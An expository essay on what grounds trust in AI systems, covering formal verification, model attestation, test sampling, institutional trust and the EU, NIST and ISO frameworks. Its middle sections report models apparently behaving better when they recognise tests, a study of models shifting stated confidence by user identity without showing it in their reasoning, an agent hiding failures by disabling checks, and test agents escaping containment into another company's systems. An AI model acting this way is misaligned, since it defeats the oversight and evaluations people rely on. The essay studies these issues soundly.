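In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but had not yet done so for any. Engineers have since made progress with conventional software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The kernel had roughly 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The American defence research agency DARPA later showed in its HACMS programme that verified software could make systems meaningfully more secure.

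Neural networks have proved harder to verify. In a 2022 competition for verification tools, one of the largest test networks was an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The properties to be verified concerned how the network handled limited changes to given images. Large language models can have thousands of times as many parameters, and the properties people care about, such as honesty, have no agreed mathematical definition.

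The British research agency ARIA funds the best-known attempt to close the gap, the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. It set out to show that advanced AI could work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, so the programme would stop paying for specialised models and put more into verification tools. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall would be valuable, but the proof would cover conventional software that AI helped to write, not the AI itself.

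In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann argues that the ability to verify AI output has not kept pace with the ability to produce it. Her example is an AI system that reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, work that might take a person between two and 17 weeks. She writes that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She proposes instead training a second mathematical object, a certificate, whose existence implies that the grid stays stable. Finding the certificate may take enormous computation, but checking it takes much less, so engineers can leave the search to an AI system they do not trust.

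If AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have less reason to worry about errors in the proofs and more reason to worry about their assumptions. According to Ammann, trust then depends mostly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people still have to read and judge.

### Showing which model ran

A sound test or proof is useless to the hospital if it concerned a different model from the one the vendor installs. To address this, the vendor can first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short number that would change if anyone altered the model. When the system ranks a scan, the vendor also produces a zero-knowledge proof that the model with that fingerprint gave this output for this input. The hospital can check this proof without seeing the model, so the vendor can keep its trade secrets.

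Hardware attestation can also help the hospital detect a substitute for the version that passed the test. A chip with a secret key built in by its maker computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs that fingerprint. The hospital then compares the signed fingerprint with that of the tested version. This generally takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the hospital must trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

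Either method could also show that a particular model produced the vendor's test results on a particular set of scans, but not that the scans resembled those of the hospital's patients, that the diagnoses were correct or that the vendor had not trained the model on the same scans. A vendor could give a valid cryptographic proof that a poor model passed an easy test. Ammann treats the transfer of verified results between organisations as an open problem and expects existing methods to need more work before they can be applied to it. Such protocols can at least make it harder for a vendor to sell a different model from the one it tested, though how far they could replace institutions is a separate question.

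### When the patients differ from the test cases

The calculation that gave 299 assumed independent, representative test cases. Three scans of the same patient are not three independent cases, and a mixed sample may conceal a higher miss rate for one type of scan. If a fifth of the 299 urgent scans came from portable bedside machines, the hospital tested only about 60 bedside scans. Finding no misses among those 60 can rule out a bedside miss rate above about 5%, but it cannot rule out the 3% rate imagined earlier.

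A model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed worse in an outside test than its developer had reported. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

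Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters, so the gap was not due to a lack of data. It may be partly because Epic identified sepsis by billing codes, while Wong's team largely used clinical criteria. Epic has since revised the model, and the study predates the current generation of AI, but a hospital choosing a system can still learn less from a large test elsewhere than from a modest one on its own patients, using its own definition of an urgent case. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment.

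Conversational systems are harder to sample because people can type anything. The UK AI Security Institute collected questions people ask to find out whether they are talking to a machine, and compared them with machine-written questions with the same purpose. The human questions were far more varied, even among those that asked directly. A vendor that tested its chat window only with machine-written questions would probably miss much of what radiologists will ask.

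A test result also applies only to one version of a system at one time. Fixing a fault can introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. Strictly, then, the hospital would have to start its 299 cases again after each update to the scan system. A system's surroundings also change. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that usage shifts and that many harms appear only once people interact with a system, when most testing is already over. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers becoming more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make the cars' earlier safety record unreliable.

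### Models that respond to who is asking

Testers also assume that a system behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but some AI models can detect signs of a test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the outside testers Apollo Research found low rates of deception. However, Fortune (2025) reported that they couldn't rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

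*User awareness in frontier models*, published in August 2026 by the nonprofit AI laboratory Transluce, reports an experiment on a related ability, recognising the user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks and changed only the apparent user. They created 280 user profiles in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The model saw the person's name, email address and occupation where a real coding assistant would find them.

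The model had four tasks, with about 100 items for each version. It predicted its own conduct in a dilemma, estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded an answer, and responded to requests that might be harmful. None of the tasks called for different responses to different users.

With well-known AI figures, the model was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said than it was with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale. These differences are small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and they were much larger for some people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, nearly eight times the typical variation among ordinary users. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat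 her borderline requests as suspicious.

Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence in 22 of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. The user's identity often appeared in the written reasoning of earlier models, including 64% of cases for GLM-4.6. It appeared in under 3% of cases for the latest GPT and Claude models, although their behaviour still shifted, and in 63% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, another recent model. Testers who read the reasoning of several of the newest models would therefore find few signs that the model had recognised the user.

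The experiment is less alarming than those figures might suggest. On average, models did not refuse well-known people less often, and the researchers mostly measured answers to fixed questions, not performance in important work. A pilot study found no effect on several tasks with fairly objective answers. Three of four detailed marking schemes also closed the gap in grades. A system that receives only pixels is unlikely to respond to a famous name, unless the test files have a label that identifies them.

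The hospital should worry more about the chat window, where the system tells radiologists how sure it is of a ranking, because stated confidence was one of the things that changed in the experiment. If a prominent researcher tested the system under her own name, it might express more doubt to her than it later would to a night-shift radiologist. Testing more cases this way wouldn't correct the error, because each would measure how the system behaves with her rather than with radiologists.

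Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. A hospital can come close to this with a silent trial, in which the system ranks live scans in the background while radiologists keep to their usual order. The trial uses the hospital's own cases and the version on offer, and little distinguishes it from ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. This limitation may be acceptable for a miss rate of 1%, since the misses will turn up during the trial, while radiologists are still reading every scan in the usual order. It is much less acceptable for a failure that might happen once in ten years and kill many people.

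## The argument for trusting institutions as well as systems

A hospital with an archive of diagnosed scans can run a silent trial. Its patients cannot, and neither can a small clinic with two radiologists and no statistician. They have to go by what the vendor, an auditor or a regulator tells them, so their evidence depends on people as well as on the software:

1. Most people who depend on an AI system cannot inspect or test it.
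2. Their evidence about the system therefore consists of what others report.
3. A report is worth only as much as the competence and honesty of whoever makes it.
4. So most people's reliance on the system is warranted only if they have good grounds for trusting the people and institutions behind the reports.

### Second-hand evidence

This dependence argument is older than modern AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argued that these beliefs were still rational because he had good reason to think someone else had done the research. If only first-hand evidence counted, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

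Second-hand reasons can justify a belief without adding evidence for it. Suppose a radiologist runs a trial, finds five misses in 1,000 urgent cases and tells a patient. The patient now has good grounds for believing the figure, because the radiologist ran the trial and knows how to run one, but the figure is no better supported than before. Hardwig concluded that a chain of such reasons must end with someone who has the evidence itself. If the vendor never measured the miss rate, hospitals that repeat the vendor's figure add no support to it, however many of them there are.

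Interviews in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want to know about AI, suggest that people fall back on such reports. One participant said that an explanation of a medical AI's reasoning would not help because judging it takes medical training. Most participants wanted to know the system's tested accuracy. Some asked how much data it had learned from, and others mentioned peer review, endorsements or the company's standing. Users can rarely check any of these themselves.

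*Trust in Science* (Rolin, 2020) describes two reasons philosophers have given for believing a reporter. One is good character, which means the reporter is honest, competent, careful and aware of the limits of what they know. The other is self-interest, which leads the reporter to tell the truth if lying is likely to end their career. Rolin thinks the two work best together, partly because self-interest protects others only where someone detects cheating and can punish it. The hospital knows very little about the character of the vendor's engineers, so it has to rely on the rules and penalties that apply to them. Hardwig also allowed laypeople to reject an expert's word when the expert stands to gain from being believed, as a vendor does when it quotes its own miss rate.

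Defenders of the technical account already accept that institutions matter as sources of evidence, so none of this refutes it. To refute it, one would have to show that institutions support trust in some way other than passing on measurements.

### The public and "AI-as-an-institution"

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, begin with people who never chose to use AI. In the usual model of trust, a person forms a view of the other party, decides whether to accept the risk, and acts. Knowles and Richards argue that members of the public get stuck at every stage. A patient, for example, cannot weigh the risks of an AI scan system, and she has no choice to make because the hospital has already bought it. Her distrust therefore puts no commercial pressure on the vendor.

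They conclude that the public can only trust or distrust what they call "AI-as-an-institution". The term refers to the wider arrangement of rules that AI companies have to follow and the people and powers that enforce them, not to the companies themselves.

Knowles and Richards draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who divided the structure of institutions into signification, legitimation and domination. Signification is the shared language of signs, such as the white coat by which a patient recognises a doctor. Legitimation covers norms and values, which become visible when someone is punished for breaking them. Domination is power over things and people, such as a regulator's power to order a product off the market. Trust grows when people see all three working together. A norm loses its influence if nobody enforces it, and the public must depend on a regulator's goodwill if nothing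 checks the regulator's power. In 2021 Knowles and Richards saw many published principles for AI but few people with the skill and authority to enforce them.

Since nobody can meet a system of rules, people judge it by its representatives. Giddens called what they do to earn trust "facework", adapting a term from the sociologist Erving Goffman. A regulator does facework when it announces that it has withdrawn a harmful product, as does a radiologist who lets a patient know who checked the software. Knowles and Richards argue that explaining a model's inner workings to the public can reduce trust, because it implies that individuals are supposed to check the model themselves. They would rather have developers write documentation for expert auditors and regulators build up a body of decided cases, as courts do. Members of the public could still challenge a system, and their lawsuits would add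 to that body of cases.

Knowles and Richards did not test this theory on the public. It also combines an explanation of how trust arises with a claim about when people should trust. These can differ, because anyone can buy a white coat and might be trusted as a doctor. Knowles and Richards answer that having to earn trust makes institutions more trustworthy. But that works only if the public can tell real enforcement from a show of it, and their argument began with how little the public can tell. Their claim that someone competent has to judge AI systems on the public's behalf is stronger.

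Knowles and Richards also point out that a system can be trustworthy even if one of its components is flawed, and that a good component doesn't guarantee a good system. Suppose the hospital learns that the software misses 3% of urgent bedside scans, and starts sending every bedside scan straight to a radiologist. Patients are safer, although the model hasn't changed. A test of the model alone would not detect the improvement, so the technical account needs at least to measure more than the model.

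### Management programmes

Kroll (2022) argues in *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase* that assurance in aviation and construction comes from a whole management programme, which includes staff, training, oversight and maintenance. An organisation can buy a tool, but it has to build this programme itself. A smoke detector, for example, protects people only if the building has an evacuation plan and somebody comes to put out the fire. Similarly, a sensor in an aircraft engine is useful only if mechanics read it and act.

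Kroll's main example is software that ranks women's job applications lower because the employer has promoted fewer women in the past. An engineer could adjust the scores so that the software passes a test for bias, but the women hired would still join a firm that promotes fewer women. He warns that a list of separate technical requirements can create this kind of "illusion of control". For the hospital, a programme might mean paying someone to compare the system's rankings with the final diagnoses every month, and teaching radiologists when to override it.

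Kroll shows what safe industries have in common more convincingly than he shows what made them safe. Dalrymple and colleagues credit the fall in bridge collapses to engineering theory, while Kroll credits the safety of bridges to management, and neither separates the two effects. Inspection also depends on theory, because an inspector who knew nothing about loads would not know where to look for cracks. Kroll also goes too far when he writes that no technical method can show that software has no vulnerabilities. The proof of the seL4 kernel rules out many kinds of vulnerability if its assumptions hold, though someone still has to make sure that they hold on the machine in use.

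### Accountability asymmetry

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) is about AI agents, which can change files and settings or start jobs on their own. DeBardeleben defines trust as willingness to delegate when the risk has been assessed and bounded. This definition leaves out goodwill and commitment, so it allows trust in a machine, but only within limits that people have set and can enforce. For example, if a radiologist reads every scan within four hours, whatever priority the AI gives it, a wrongly ranked patient waits at most four hours. This limit reduces the harm from each miss but doesn't make misses rarer.

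An AI agent asked to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing could loosen a numerical tolerance or switch off a diagnostic check, which would let the job finish but hide the real problem. A scientist might be tempted to do the same, but she would know that being found out could damage her career. The agent has no career to damage, and although engineers may retrain it or shut it down, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry.

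He separates four things often offered as solutions to the same problem. Alignment, or training a model to behave as intended, acts on the model. Accountability acts on a person, who knows beforehand that misconduct may have consequences. Liability acts on the company and affects the model only through the company's decisions. What he calls structural trust depends on how people set the system up: what it may change, who reviews the changes and whether anyone can undo them.

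In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. DeBardeleben objects to describing the agents as having gone rogue. On the evidence he had, they were still pursuing their assigned goal, and people had set that goal, weakened the agents' refusals and relied on containment that failed.

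One objection is that an autopilot can't fear dismissal either, yet holding the manufacturer and the airline responsible seems to be enough. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but adds that liability takes effect only after the damage unless it leads the company to set up controls that work beforehand. His argument also doesn't show that people are safer than machines because they can be deterred. Fear of dismissal can lead people to hide mistakes, and software that errs less often may be the better choice even though nothing can deter it. This difference in deterrence matters little for software that only summarises records, but much more for an agent that can alter or delete them.

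### Evidence, redress and acceptable errors

Institutions provide evidence that a system is reliable. They also make someone answerable when it fails, so that the people it harmed can get an explanation and compensation. And they decide which errors are acceptable, ideally in a way that those affected can regard as legitimate. A single regulator may do all three jobs, which makes them easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to ask which would remain if the scan system never missed an urgent case.

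Even if a system were perfect, anyone who didn't already know that would still need evidence. A patient, for example, can't tell a perfect system from one that the vendor merely advertises as perfect.

If a diagnostic system missed nothing, there would be little need for redress. This is the best point in favour of the technical account. As a system becomes more reliable, people need compensation less often, and most people would rather be diagnosed promptly than win a lawsuit.

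Even a perfect system would not reduce the need to decide which errors are acceptable. It could only be perfect by some definition of "urgent", and somebody has to choose that definition and decide, for example, whether a slow-growing tumour counts. Moving one patient up the queue also moves others down, however accurate the software is.

The choice is starker when systems are imperfect. The system imagined earlier missed four of 800 urgent scans from fixed machines and six of 200 from portable ones. Suppose a rival misses eight of the 800 and two of the 200. Both systems miss ten of the 1,000 scans, but the rival has the same miss rate on both types of machine, while most of the original's misses are on scans from portable machines, which are used at the bedside. More testing would make these figures more precise, but it would not show which system the hospital should prefer.

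Even accepting a test result involves a judgement of this kind. Rolin describes the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's argument that scientists who accept a hypothesis also judge, at least implicitly, how bad it would be to be wrong. If the hospital raised its standard from 95% to 99% confidence, it would need 459 urgent cases instead of 299. Statisticians can calculate both numbers, but the choice between them depends on how the hospital weighs the drawbacks of delay against the risk of buying a bad system.

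Patients are vulnerable to the errors the hospital has decided to tolerate, and in accepting that vulnerability they trust whoever made the decision. They cannot learn from measurements of the software whether those people considered their interests. The choice of which errors to tolerate is therefore a matter of trust, though a defender of the technical account might reply that it is a question of ethics or politics instead.

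### Checking directly and learning from use

The dependence argument relies on most people being unable to check an AI system, but some can. The hospital's radiologists can compare the software's rankings with their own diagnoses, so perhaps they need no institution.

Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was calculated. The hospital's trial is much smaller, but the radiologist who runs it still relies on colleagues' diagnoses, a statistician's calculations and the IT department's assurance that the tested version is the one on sale.

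Still, relying on colleagues whose work one could check differs from relying on people whose work one couldn't follow. A radiologist, for example, can reread a colleague's scan. Direct checking gives the hospital a shorter chain of reports and better ways to test each one. It helps the patient less, who hears about the trial second-hand.

Long use can also provide evidence of reliability without an auditor. People who take the same lift every day for ten years don't ask to see its certificate before getting in. A radiologist who dictates reports to speech-recognition software sees every mistake on the screen and soon knows how far to rely on it. When errors are frequent, visible and harmless, such experience is a good answer to the dependence argument.

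Relying on experience works badly when users don't see the failures. An employer that uses software to reject job applicants never finds out how well they would have done. In the hospital, someone does eventually read the scans in the slow queue, but unless somebody records which ones were urgent, after five years the staff will have only a general impression that the system is fine. Experience provides evidence about rare failures only when an organisation collects it. Kroll notes, for example, that companies that rank web pages and advertisements have whole teams checking whether the rankings still work.

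### Replacing institutions with protocols

People who distrust institutions may hope to do without them. Knowles and colleagues cite research finding that Bitcoin users preferred the authority of algorithms to that of conventional institutions, which they saw as untrustworthy. Cryptographic proofs have a similar appeal, but they show only which model ran, not whether the model was good.

In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol that would also judge quality. It divides an AI system's written reasoning into segments and distributes them among many auditors, who may be simple programs, language models or human experts. Each auditor puts down a deposit and commits to its votes before seeing anyone else's. Auditors earn fees for good work and lose part of their deposit for bad work. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter, records the verdicts. Huang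 and colleagues want economic incentives to replace trust.

Examining a model's reasoning can reveal errors that a test of its final answer would miss. In one example, two models calculate the same correct stroke-risk score for a patient, but one of them got it by luck after confusing his age with other measurements.

The guarantees depend on strong assumptions, however. Huang and colleagues assume that fewer than a third of the auditors are dishonest and that auditors make their errors independently. If 15 auditors each misjudge a segment 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 0.4% of the time. If all 15 run the same language model and make the same errors, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time. In one worked example, Huang and colleagues put an honest auditor's chance of failing to make a profit over a day below one in 10<sup>88</sup>.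 The chance that the assumptions are wrong is far larger. In their experiments, the system reached 72.4% accuracy, better than the alternatives they tried but far below what a hospital would need.

The protocol would also need people to write its rules, settle disputes and prepare the test items with known answers that are used to catch careless auditors. People with more money staked have more weight in votes on changing the rules, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that wealthy participants might come to dominate. They plan to monitor this and cap the stakes. A body that sets rules, penalises members and limits concentrations of power is an institution, even if software carries out many of its decisions.

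It might still be a better institution than a single auditor paid by the vendor, because it would be harder to bribe and would leave a public record. But it would mostly supply evidence. Its penalties fall on auditors and do nothing for a patient harmed by a bad verdict, and a vote weighted by money is a poor way to decide which patients should bear the errors.

### Who vouches for the institutions

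If the hospital needs grounds for trusting an auditor, it seems to need a report on the auditor, and then grounds for trusting whoever wrote that report. Hardwig saw that asking other experts to check one expert only extends our reliance on experts. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, found the same problem in the rules, policing and insurance-like arrangements that protect trust between strangers. People have to trust the guardians of trust too. These guardians create new opportunities for abuse, and society sometimes responds to their failures by trusting more guardians.

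Adding overseers can make matters worse. If the hospital is 90% sure of each of three links in a chain of reports, and its doubts about them are independent, it should be only about 73% sure that the whole chain is sound. An accreditor who vouches for the auditor therefore helps only if the hospital has better reason to believe the accreditor than it already had to believe the auditor. A second auditor who examines the software from scratch is more useful, because the hospital then has two separate assessments of it.

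Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, argues that reputation keeps institutions honest because the community that an institution watches over also watches the institution. This depends on people being able to see what officials do, so it works less well for an auditor of medical software, whose carelessness may not show for years.

Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, quotes the philosopher David Hume's advice to design constitutions as if everyone in power were a knave. His advice is sensible when writing rules, but some honest people are still needed to enforce those rules against knaves. A lecture on trust hosted by the University of Cambridge concedes that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, and that at some point people have to trust.

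Trust can be warranted despite the regress, because it requires good evidence rather than certainty. People can have good evidence without every guarantee being backed by another. The hospital can learn whether an auditor has ever failed a product, and can rerun a sample of the auditor's tests, without needing another overseer.

### When institutions do harm

A bad institution can leave people worse off than no institution would. Suppose that 20 of the 100 scan systems on the market are unsafe, and that a certifier passes all the safe ones and half the unsafe ones. About 11% of certified systems are then unsafe, compared with 20% of all systems, so the certificate is informative. But suppose hospitals used to run their own trials, which passed every safe system and caught nine out of ten unsafe ones. About 2% of the systems that passed those trials were unsafe. If hospitals now rely on the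 certificate instead of running trials, they will buy unsafe systems more than four times as often.

This is consistent with the dependence argument, which says that reliance on a system is warranted only when people have good grounds for trusting the institutions behind it. But it is a reason not to treat the mere existence of an auditor or regulator as good grounds. Knowles and Richards recognise this danger and warn that companies could use documentation to whitewash their products. The hospital should find out what the certifier examined before deciding which of its own checks to give up.

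## How frameworks of trustworthy AI differ from technical accounts

Suppose the vendor's brochure also calls the scan system "trustworthy AI". The phrase usually refers to a published framework in which a government or standards body lists the qualities an AI system and the organisation behind it should have. These frameworks cover law, ethics and management as well as the software's behaviour, so they put the sociotechnical account into practice. Checking whether the system is trustworthy in this wider sense is harder than checking whether it misses at most 1% of urgent cases, which the hospital knows how to do.

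### What the frameworks require

In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an expert group set three conditions: AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness here covers the system's social surroundings as well as its engineering. According to the guidelines' overview, which The IT Law Wiki reproduces, AI has to meet all three, because none is sufficient alone. The group also listed seven requirements, which would mean roughly the following for the hospital:

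- Human agency and oversight: radiologists can make informed decisions about a ranking and overrule it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, and the hospital has a fallback if it fails.
- Privacy and data governance: the hospital protects patients' scans, checks their quality and controls who can see them.
- Transparency: staff can trace how the system reached a ranking and know its limitations.
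- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system has no unfair bias against any group of patients, and disabled staff can use it.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, including future generations, and does not damage the environment.
- Accountability: someone answers for the system, auditors can examine it, and patients it harms can get redress.

Technical robustness is the only requirement that closely matches the properties measured in the technical account, although tests can also reveal some kinds of bias. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers.

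The American framework makes technical evidence more central. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, privacy, fairness (which includes managing harmful bias), security and resilience, explainability and interpretability, and accountability and transparency. NIST considers validity and reliability necessary for trustworthiness and treats them as the base for the other characteristics. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.

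NIST also distinguishes accuracy (closeness to the true values) from robustness (performing well in varied circumstances). The two can conflict, since a scan system tuned to one hospital's machines might be more accurate there but less robust elsewhere. The rest of the framework describes what organisations should do, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Governing applies to all of an organisation's work on AI risk, while the other three can apply to a particular system.

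ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, is much shorter and defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". An advisory group of the bodies' joint technical committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, proposed this wording after collecting contributions and working out what they had in common.

Whether a system is trustworthy by this definition depends largely on whose expectations count. A mediocre system is trustworthy if radiologists expect mediocre performance and can verify it, but no system is trustworthy if patients expect that no urgent scan will ever wait. The definition also implies that an excellent system is not trustworthy if nobody can check its performance, whereas people ordinarily think that someone can deserve trust without being able to prove it. The stricter rule makes sense for a buyer, since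 a hospital gains little from a system's quality if it can't tell that system from a bad one.

### Status and revisions

None of the three documents is law. The European expert group published its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft, and organisations tried out the checklist from June to December of that year. The 2019 guidelines remain in place, though the EU has since passed a binding AI Act.

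NIST is revising its framework, which it released in January 2023. According to a notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The agency's main page on the framework, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), lists as additions a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

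NIST's *Trustworthy and responsible SI* still lists the seven characteristics, including fairness, but uses a new name for AI. An executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

ISO (2022) lists the vocabulary as a first edition whose review has closed, so the committee can now confirm, revise or withdraw it.

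Once NIST finishes its revision, a system could start or stop qualifying as trustworthy without any change to its software. A miss rate seems more stable because 1% means the same under any government, but a vendor can still lower it by quietly narrowing its definition of "urgent".

### How the two approaches compare

The table sets the technical account beside the three frameworks.

| | Technical account | EU guidelines | NIST framework | ISO/IEC definition |
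|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is judged | The system's behaviour under stated conditions | The system, its lawfulness and its effects on people | The system and how the organisation manages its risks | Whatever stakeholders expect of the system and its services |
| What counts as evidence | Test results and proofs | Checklist answers, records and audits | Measurements, documentation and monitoring | Anything that verifies that the system meets an expectation |
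| Who judges | Anyone able to repeat the test or check the proof | Mostly developers and deployers | Mostly the organisation using the framework | The definition does not specify |
| Can the result be falsified? | Yes | For some requirements | For the measured characteristics, but hardly for the overall balance | Yes, once someone has stated the expectations precisely |
| Which failures are missed | Unlawful uses, unfair choices, lack of redress | Careless or dishonest self-assessment | Bad compromises that the organisation has documented well | Harms that no stakeholder thought to mention |

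A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Thirty misses in 1,000 urgent cases would effectively refute the vendor's claim of a 1% miss rate. It is harder to think of an observation that would refute the claim that a system is "appropriately transparent", so a vendor can keep making that claim almost whatever happens.

One remedy is to break each general claim into smaller ones that can be tested. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) compared thirteen frameworks for auditing AI, including ALTAI and NIST's, and found that they relied mostly on documents and occasional reviews. It proposes linking every claim to a control, and every control to evidence that is checked continuously and either passes or fails. For example, the hospital could turn "human oversight" into "radiologists can overrule any ranking", provide an override button,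 and check every week that it works. A failed check would count against the claim of human oversight.

These checks make a framework much easier to falsify, but they can measure the wrong thing. For example, the button might work every week even though no radiologist dares to press it. Lupo and colleagues demonstrated the method by applying the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. They also rated their framework as ready for continuous assurance, but they used a benchmark they had devised themselves, so the rating is weak evidence that the framework would catch real failures.

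### Four test cases

An insurer might use the scan system to find signs of disease in applicants so that it can reject them, in a country where the law forbids this. Testing the system's accuracy would not reveal the problem. The European guidelines rule out this use because it is unlawful. Lawfulness is not among NIST's seven characteristics, but two of them, privacy and fairness, would cover this case, and the framework separately calls for organisations to understand their legal duties. The ISO/IEC definition gives no clear answer, because the system meets the insurer's expectations but not the applicants'.

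A defender of the technical account can correctly reply that the insurer is at fault and the software is fine. But an applicant deciding whether to hand over her scans also needs to know about the insurer, and the software's accuracy only makes her position worse. The European guidelines include the right question for her, but under their checklist, the insurer answers it.

A diligent organisation can still use an unreliable model. A hospital might have an oversight committee, trained staff and monthly reviews, but a scan system that misses 8% of urgent cases. The system would fail under the technical account. It should also fail under the European guidelines and NIST's framework, since both require reliability. But NIST leaves the exact thresholds to human judgement. An assessor who mainly reads documents would find the minutes, training records and risk register in good order, and might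 pass the system despite its poor performance.

The hospital's diligence is still valuable if it includes measurement. Suppose the hospital has 50 urgent cases a month and its reviews find every miss. With a miss rate of 8%, it has about a 77% chance of seeing three or more misses in the first month. If the vendor's figure of 1% were correct, that would happen in only about 1.4% of months, so the hospital will probably discover the problem quickly. A single verdict on both the hospital and the system would mislead patients, because they have good reason to trust the hospital to notice and withdraw a bad system but not to trust the system itself.

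A verified component can also fail when someone moves it to a new setting. Suppose engineers have proved that the hospital's queue software places every scan marked urgent ahead of the others. Three hospitals then each install a copy and share their radiologists. The proof still holds for each queue, but an urgent scan at one hospital may wait while a radiologist reads routine scans from another.

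The technical account works well here if someone reads the specification, which covers only the order within one queue. The frameworks give a more general warning. NIST ties validity to a specific intended use, so the new arrangement needs a new validation. That requirement would not identify the flaw by itself, but it makes someone responsible for looking for it.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a system could meet a leading management standard, pass the EU's assessment for high-risk AI and follow NIST's framework, yet not measurably benefit its users. For example, a hospital whose radiologists already read every scan within 15 minutes could buy an excellent system for ranking scans by urgency and still not treat any patient sooner.

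The technical account also misses this failure if it measures only the ranking. The European guidelines state that AI should benefit people, but that statement is not a test that the hospital's purchase could fail. Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten governance instruments on how well they cover real-world impact. Eight scored "partial", two scored "none", and no instrument scored "strong".

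It is less clear that uselessness makes a product untrustworthy. An umbrella may be useless in a desert and still be perfectly reliable. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a technology with known risks needs a benefit to justify them, but the lack of a benefit is mainly a reason not to buy the system. If the hospital considers only whether it can trust the system, it may overlook whether it needs one.

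### Conflicting requirements without a common scale

Critics of these frameworks object that their requirements can conflict. NIST accepts this, noting for example that making a system easier to interpret can reduce its accuracy or its users' privacy, and that methods that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce. Analysis can measure these trade-offs, but how to resolve them depends on the values at stake. The European expert group also addressed tensions between ethical requirements in its final text, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

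Nor is there an agreed scale for comparing the requirements. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) explicitly leaves levels of trustworthiness outside its scope. Suppose an assessor invents a scale from 0 to 10 and scores two scan systems on it:

| | Accuracy | Explainability | Privacy | Average | Average with accuracy counted twice | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
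| System A | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 4 |
| System B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

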